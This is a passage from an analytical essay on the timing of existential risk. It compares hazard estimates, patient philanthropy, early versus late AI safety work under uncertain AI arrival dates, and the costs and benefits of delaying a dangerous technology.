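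If the total hazard were 1% per century and the biological hazard 0.5%, the costs would be about 50 cents and $50, and the programme would beat the benchmark at either cost.

Thorstad makes a related objection to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considered a future with 10¹⁶ lives on Earth over the next billion years and concluded that reducing existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Thorstad replies that this seemingly small cut requires an enormous fall in the hazard. If the hazard is constant, it must be below two in a million per century for humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting a billion years. That is roughly a hundred thousand times lower than many estimates of the present risk.

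The reply is right if the hazard is constant, but someone who believes in an acute window can reject that assumption. Suppose the hazard is 20% in each of this century and the next, and that humanity, if it survives both, has a 1% chance of lasting a billion years. Lowering this century's hazard by about 1.25 in a million would then raise the overall chance of lasting that long by one in a hundred million. A tiny change in cumulative risk can therefore require a tiny or an enormous change in this century's hazard, depending on the hazard in later centuries. Thorstad mostly sets the acute window aside in this paper, so its figures are best read as showing what follows without one.

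### Counting only people alive now

The far future also matters less if few people will live in it. Most demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 and then decline, and the decline may be permanent. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and no more than 20 to 30 billion people are ever born after today. On that projection, even if humanity never suffered a catastrophe, the future would contain only about four times as many people as are alive now. Fertility could recover, and Thorstad acknowledges considerable uncertainty over such long periods.

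Some people would value a cut in the risk only for saving the roughly eight billion people now alive, leaving out future generations. Ord's hazard of 0.18% a year would mean about 15 million expected deaths a year if all of it were extinction risk, though some of it isn't. The tournament experts' 0.08% gives about 6 million, and the superforecasters' 0.013% gives about 1 million.

Those are averages over possible outcomes. In most years, nobody would die from such a catastrophe, and in one year everyone might.

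Here the value of risk reduction rises in direct proportion to the present hazard. Cutting the yearly hazard by a tenth saves about 1.5 million expected lives a year if the hazard is 0.18%, but only about 100,000 if it is 0.013%. The Simple Model gives a different result because it also counts later centuries, and a high constant hazard makes humanity less likely to reach them.

Whether the hazard rises or falls after 2150 makes practically no difference to this reader, since almost nobody alive today will still be living then. A person with forty years left to live would lose only about a year and a half of that, on average, to a constant hazard of 0.18% a year. Postponing a catastrophe also becomes much more valuable. An eighty-year delay would allow most people now alive to live out their lives, although it might do nothing for humanity's chance of lasting a million years.

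Whether work on existential risk benefits present people enough to justify its cost then depends on how much risk each dollar removes. Tarsney mentions an estimate by Benjamin Todd that $100 billion could reduce extinction risk by one percentage point. If the catastrophe would have killed all eight billion people now alive, that would save 80 million expected lives at about $1,250 each. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that one of the best health programmes saved a life for about $3,000. On Todd's figure, reducing extinction risk would be the better choice even for someone who gives no weight to future generations.

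Tarsney's own cautious assumption is that $1 million buys a 2 in 100 trillion increase in the chance of survival, which gives a cost of about $6 billion per life instead. The two figures differ by a factor of five million, far more than the highest and lowest estimates of the yearly hazard do. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be cheap enough to justify by its benefits to people alive today, and his argument about high lasting risk does little to weaken that justification.

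## Dividing effort between early and late dangers

Someone who has decided to spend money on reducing existential risk still has to choose between the dangers of the next few years and those of later decades or centuries. The early dangers don't take priority just because they come first, since humanity has to survive the later ones too. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and an 80% chance of surviving the next, its chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Raising either chance to 90% would raise the chance of surviving both to 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%.

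The early improvement has one small advantage, which is that it also makes people more likely to live through this century. That is worth a tenth of a century, very little if a long, safe future follows.

The size of the dangers can matter more than their order. If the chance of survival is 80% this century and 95% in the next, an extra percentage point this century adds 0.95 points to the chance of surviving both, while an extra point in the next adds only 0.8. This favours work on the more dangerous century equally whether it comes first or second.

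When early and late dangers otherwise have equal claims on effort, the early ones usually take priority, because if people neglect them now, no one can make up for it later. People in the twenty-second century can't reduce the risks of the 2030s, but they can work on the risks of their own time, probably with more knowledge and money than anyone has today.

### Which work to do first

In his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord argues that the best time to work depends on the kind of work. His reason for waiting, which he calls nearsightedness, is that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. He imagines a researcher who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She might later learn that another danger mattered more, that regulation would have helped more than research, or that ordinary AI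 researchers would have solved her problem anyway.

Other work loses value if people put it off. Someone who learns a skill early can use it for longer, and a field heading in the wrong direction wastes less effort if it changes course sooner. Money and movements can grow, and Ord thinks an hour of early recruiting could well lead to a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to be done in sequence, so it needs a head start, but he is unsure how many years.

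He concluded that people should first build up knowledge, influence, money and supporters, and leave most research on particular dangers until later. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much as usual. He made exceptions for early research that helps people judge whether a danger is real, earns a new field academic respect, or gives a movement something concrete to organize around.

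This advice depends on how far away the danger is. Ord expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away, based on a survey with median dates of 2040 and 2050 for roughly human-level AI. His own median for transformative AI is now 2038. The expected date has hardly changed, but twelve years have passed, so his argument for postponing research on AI is now much weaker.

#### The case for early research

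Nobody knows when the danger will arrive. If it arrives early, few people will have worked on it by then, so each extra person would make more difference. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) develops this objection, and Ord accepts it in a note at the end of his essay.

Cotton-Barratt compares safety work for a world in which AI arrives within 20 years with work for a world in which it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. Using S for "soon" and L for "later", he writes

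value of S work ÷ value of L work = (p_S/p_L) × (n_S/n_L) × (r_L/r_S)

Here p is the chance of each case, n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and r is the total work done by the time AI arrives. The last ratio is upside down because of diminishing returns. He assumes that the chance of solving the problem rises with the logarithm of the work done, so an extra unit of work helps in proportion to 1/r.

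Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford gave him estimates of the three ratios, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. These multiply to 3.3, so preparing for early arrival came out about three times as valuable, even though the researchers thought early arrival was between four and five times less likely.

But this assumes that work done today doesn't attract more work. Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes that it does, so that adding 1% to all the work done so far makes the total permanently 1% higher. The value of extra work then depends on how much work people have already done on each problem. The median estimate was that later arrival had received three times as much work as early arrival. An extra unit of work therefore raises the total for early arrival by three times as large a percentage, but 0.22 × 3 is only 0.66, so work for later arrival is about one and a half times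 as valuable.

He thinks the truth lies between the two models, and concludes only that neither kind of work is worth several orders of magnitude more than the other. Even that may be too confident, because the direct model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate of each ratio and 153 with the highest.

The estimates are also eleven years old. Ord's current forecast gives transformative AI at least a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years and at most a 40% chance of arriving 20 to 70 years from now. That raises the first ratio from 0.22 to at least 1.25. With the other medians unchanged, work for early arrival would now have the advantage in both models, by at least 19 to 1 in one and 3.75 to 1 in the other. The real advantage is probably smaller, because many more people now work on AI safety, so early arrival is less neglected than in 2015.

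### Saving money for later

In an interview with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'…*, the economist Philip Trammell argues that most donors should consider investing their money and leaving it for others to spend long after they die. At a return of 5% a year, $1,000 grows to about $130,000 after a century and $17 million after two.

Trammell thinks returns are high partly because most people are impatient. A hundred-year lease on land costs about 90% as much as owning it outright, so someone willing to wait a century can buy all later use of the land for the remaining 10%. Like MacAskill, he expects later donors to know more. For example, nobody two hundred years ago could have known that mosquito nets prevent malaria. There may also be moments when money has far more influence than it does now, such as a convention to write a world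 constitution after a third world war.

His argument depends little on how dangerous the present is. If the danger stayed high for four centuries, he would still invest, because the fund would have far more to spend in the 350th year. A period of high risk that lasts for centuries therefore doesn't justify spending now unless the next few years offer much better opportunities than the rest of the period.

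Trammell also argues that if the benefit rises with the logarithm of spending and the present is an ordinary time, patient donors should spend a share of their money each year equal to the yearly chance that the money becomes useless. That can happen if humanity dies out, someone seizes the fund, or its trustees drift from its purpose. After a brief look at old foundations and religious orders, he guessed that seizure and drift together come to about 0.5% a year. Adding Ord's estimate of existential risk, 0.18% a year, gives a spending rate of about 0.7%. Even if the extinction risk were 1% a year, the rate would be only 1.5%. A high risk greatly changes when donors should spend only if spending now can reduce it.

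Uncertainty about returns raises a fund's average growth, which seems to strengthen the case for waiting. If a fund is equally likely to earn nothing or 10% every year for a century, it grows on average about 6,900-fold, compared with about 130-fold at a steady 5%. Trammell, like Gollier, is averaging future values. Lempel pointed out in the interview that all the gain comes from the case where returns are 10%, and in that case the fund would already be enormous and each extra dollar would do less good.

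#### If AI arrives first

Trammell concedes that anyone who expects transformative AI soon has an important but brief chance to spend. AI might destroy humanity, or it might make everyone so rich that donors have nothing left to do. He adds that AI might make saved money more productive and property more secure, which would favour saving. Tristan Cook, who has helped model the timing of spending on AI safety, thinks that money probably won't be useful after AGI arrives and that donors should give faster.

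On Ord's forecast, a donor who cares about risk from AI would do about 0.9 times as much good by investing until 2038 as by giving now, if a dollar reduces the risk equally well at either date. At 5% a year the money grows 1.8-fold, but there is an even chance that it comes too late. On Kokotajlo's forecast, waiting until the end of 2032 would do only about half as much good as giving now.

The weak point is the assumption about how much risk reduction a dollar buys. According to *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, there is no simple model or empirical finding on how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time. Donors might do better to save some money until just before AGI arrives, when they would know more about the systems involved. The model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, which Cook worked on, includes a "fire alarm" after which a funder can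 spend whatever is left, perhaps more effectively than before. Cook acknowledges that Trammell found a subtle problem with how the model handles this.

Patient funders might also leave early spending to impatient ones. In the simplest cases in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021), patient funders spend nothing early and impatient ones spend nothing later. Trammell applied similar reasoning to COVID-19, a crisis that would do most of its damage within a few years and that governments and impatient donors were already willing to pay to address. But if impatient funders ignore the chance of an early existential catastrophe and patient ones hold back, no one will pay to reduce that risk.

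### Planning without a date

Much of this depends on when transformative AI arrives, and Ord thinks the evidence is too weak to date it precisely. In *Broad Timelines*, he asks what people should do if they take that uncertainty seriously. He chose to forecast transformative AI because its arrival is likely to badly disrupt plans that would produce results only afterward.

He has two reasons for spreading the probability widely. One is that well-informed people disagree. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gave a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone who accepts one of these views and rules out the other has to be very sure that their judgment is better than that of the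 experts who disagree.

Many individual forecasters are also unsure. Kokotajlo is known for expecting AI early. His most likely year is 2028 and his median is 2030, but his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

Ord breaks Kokotajlo's forecast down by American presidential term. The forecast gives a 28% chance that AI arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. The next term is the most likely and also contains the median year, but someone who planned only for that term would have an almost two-thirds chance of being unprepared.

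He warns policymakers against picking whichever credible date suits them, like a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also warns them against waiting until the date becomes clear, because by then only crude and hurried measures will be possible.

Ord recommends that governments, universities and civil society hedge against early arrival by giving it more weight than its probability alone would justify, because people would be least prepared for it. He suspects that specialists in AI risk have already gone further, perhaps betting on an early date and neglecting work that needs five years or more to produce results.

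If AI arrives in 2035, he expects the world to be different by then. Other companies might lead the field, using methods that don't yet exist, and China might have built a strong chip industry. High unemployment might have made strict regulation popular. People who want to be useful in that world should be less willing to tailor their plans to today's politicians and companies, or to make claims that will discredit them if nothing dramatic happens for a decade.

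Late arrival also leaves time for slow projects such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book. Ord thinks a book takes about five years to have a real effect, and he gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving sooner. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have without that deadline. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have joined in the 17 years since, almost all of them too late to count in a three-year plan. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for the chance that transformative AI arrives first.

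#### Whether early arrival offers more influence

The value of hedging depends on how much people can achieve if AI arrives early. Ord thinks work on AI safety and governance is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the chance that a slow project finishes too late.

Others go further and argue that most people should concentrate on the possibility that AI arrives early. They say that early arrival is more dangerous and that plans for the near future are more likely to suit the circumstances, because less will have changed. They add that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes later, whereas a ten-year plan may be worth nothing if AI arrives in two years.

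But a more dangerous world isn't always easier to influence. Two years may be too short to negotiate a treaty or train a generation of researchers, so if AI arrives early, people could face a large risk with few ways to reduce it. The choice also depends on people's goals. Someone who mainly wants civilisation to make good use of a safe future may have more influence if AI arrives late. These are judgements, and nobody has measured how much influence people would have in either case.

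#### Two projects compared

Suppose two projects start at the end of 2026, and each is useful only if it pays off before transformative AI arrives. A short project, such as a training course for officials, pays off in two years, and a long one, such as a new research institute, pays off in ten. The payoffs would come at the end of 2028 and the end of 2036, just before presidential terms end in January 2029 and January 2037. By Kokotajlo's figures for each term, the short project therefore has about a 72% chance of paying off in time, and the long one about 24%.

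If the long project would do five times as much good as the short one, its expected value is 0.24 × 5, or 1.2, compared with 0.72 for the short one. Someone who planned for the median year, 2030, would choose the short project however much good the long one could do, because the long one would be six years too late.

Planning for the median can also make a long project look too good. Both projects would have produced results by 2038, Ord's median. But interpolating between the points he gives suggests that the short project has about a 90% chance of being in time and the long one about 55%. If the long project would do only one and a half times as much good as the short one, planning for the median favors the long project, even though the short one does slightly more expected good over the whole distribution.

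| Arrival forecast | Good done by the long project if in time (short = 1) | Planning for the median year | Planning for the whole distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, median 2030 | 5 | short wins, 1 to 0 | long wins, 1.2 to 0.72 |
| Ord, median 2038 | 1.5 | long wins, 1.5 to 1 | short wins, 0.9 to 0.83 |

On Kokotajlo's forecast, the long project has to do at least 3 times as much good as the short one, and on Ord's about 1.6 times as much. Neither figure can be calculated from the median year alone.

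The result changes again if work does more good when AI arrives early. With Kokotajlo's figures, if the short project does k times as much good when AI arrives in the next presidential term, its expected value is 0.35k + 0.37. That exceeds 1.2 when k is above about 2.4, which is well within the range of Cotton-Barratt's estimates of how much more neglected early arrival might be.

A funder can split the budget between the two projects. If the benefit of each project rises with the logarithm of the money spent on it, the best split is proportional to their expected values. With expected values of 0.72 and 1.2, the short project gets 37.5% of the budget and the long one 62.5%. A funder planning for 2030 would give the short project the whole budget.

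### Delaying a dangerous technology

People could try to delay the arrival date instead of preparing for it. If every arrival date on Kokotajlo's forecast came four years later, the short project would be almost certain to produce results in time, and the long project's chance of doing so would rise from 24% to 37%. The delay benefits humanity only if the projects reduce the danger, since otherwise it just postpones the catastrophe.

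The benefit of delaying a technology depends on whether the danger comes from its arrival or continues for as long as it exists. AI is of the first kind if its arrival is a single test that humanity passes or fails. Delaying AI then reduces the total risk only if the delay makes failure less likely.

While AI is delayed, the other dangers continue. Suppose AI arriving today would have a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that successful AI would end all other risks. Ord's estimates put those other risks at about 0.07% a year, or 0.7% over a ten-year delay. The delay would improve humanity's chances only if the risk from AI fell below about 9.4%. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites a survey in which experts gave an average of 18% for the chance that human-level AI causes an existential catastrophe. If the risk started at 18%, it would have to fall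 below 17.4%, again a drop of about 0.6 percentage points.

That is a low bar for ten years of safety research. But if the other risks were 0.5% a year, perhaps because of a tense nuclear rivalry, the failure chance would have to fall from 10% to about 5.4%. If AI wouldn't reduce the other risks at all, the delay wouldn't increase them, and any fall in the failure chance would be a gain.

Delay can also backfire if only some developers accept it. Suppose a careful developer has a 5% chance of failure and could lower it to 4% by pausing, while a reckless rival has a 15% chance of failure. If the pause gives the rival a 20% chance of getting there first, the overall risk rises from 5% to 6.2%. Pausing lowers the overall risk only if the chance of being overtaken is below about 9%.

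Engineered pathogens are closer to the other kind of danger. In the version of Clancy's model based on the experts' answers, they pose an extinction hazard of 0.0228% a year from about 2038. If good defences will exist by a fixed year regardless of when the pathogens appear, delaying the pathogens by ten years removes ten years of exposure, or about 0.23 percentage points of risk. But if people would develop those defences only in response to the threat, say thirty years after it appears, humanity still faces thirty years of exposure, and the delay postpones the risk without reducing it.

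### When awareness of the risk makes people impatient

People might also care less about the future once they believe it may not come. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models this effect mathematically. Let m be the chance that a person dies in a given year from ordinary causes, and M the chance that humanity dies out that year. A selfish person with no other reason for impatience multiplies the value of next year's consumption by (1 − M)(1 − m), because either event would keep them from enjoying it.

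Ordinary death matters less to someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves. If births exactly replace deaths, the family continues, and the multiplier becomes 1 − M. But extinction would kill the children too. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe extinction is more likely will become more impatient and less willing to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction.

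This impatience comes from uncertainty about when humanity will end. If everyone knew the exact date, the model's discount rate before then would reflect only ordinary mortality.

They allow an exception when people believe that a particular measure will lower the extinction risk, because those people can support the measure and lower their estimate of the danger at the same time. This suggests that campaigners should present a credible remedy along with the warning.

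The paradox is a theoretical result, and Growiec and Prettner didn't measure anyone's behaviour. The effect would also be small at most published estimates of the hazard. Macroeconomic models typically use a discount rate of about 5% a year, at which a benefit fifty years away is worth 7.7% of its full value. Adding Ord's 0.18% a year, treated as if it were all extinction risk, lowers that to 7.0%. A higher hazard also means that cutting it by a given fraction saves more of the people now alive, which counteracts the paradox. The paradox could matter more to someone who believed the risk was several per cent a year and that nothing would reduce it.

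### From timing to priorities

A belief about timing supports a priority only when combined with some further assumption about what people can do.

| Belief about timing | Priority it supports | Extra assumption needed |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard is high now and will later fall | Reducing present dangers | People now can reduce them permanently |
| Most of the risk comes after this century | Building knowledge, institutions and funds | They will last and keep their purpose until people need them |
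| The hazard will stay high for centuries | Investing now and spending later | Later money will reduce more risk, even allowing for the chance of losing the fund |
| Transformative AI may well arrive within a few years | Safety work that pays off quickly | So little time is enough to make a difference |
| The arrival date is very uncertain | A mixture of short and long projects | Each kind of work has diminishing returns |
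| The danger comes from a technology's arrival | Delaying it | The time gained lowers the chance of failure by more than the delay adds in other risks |
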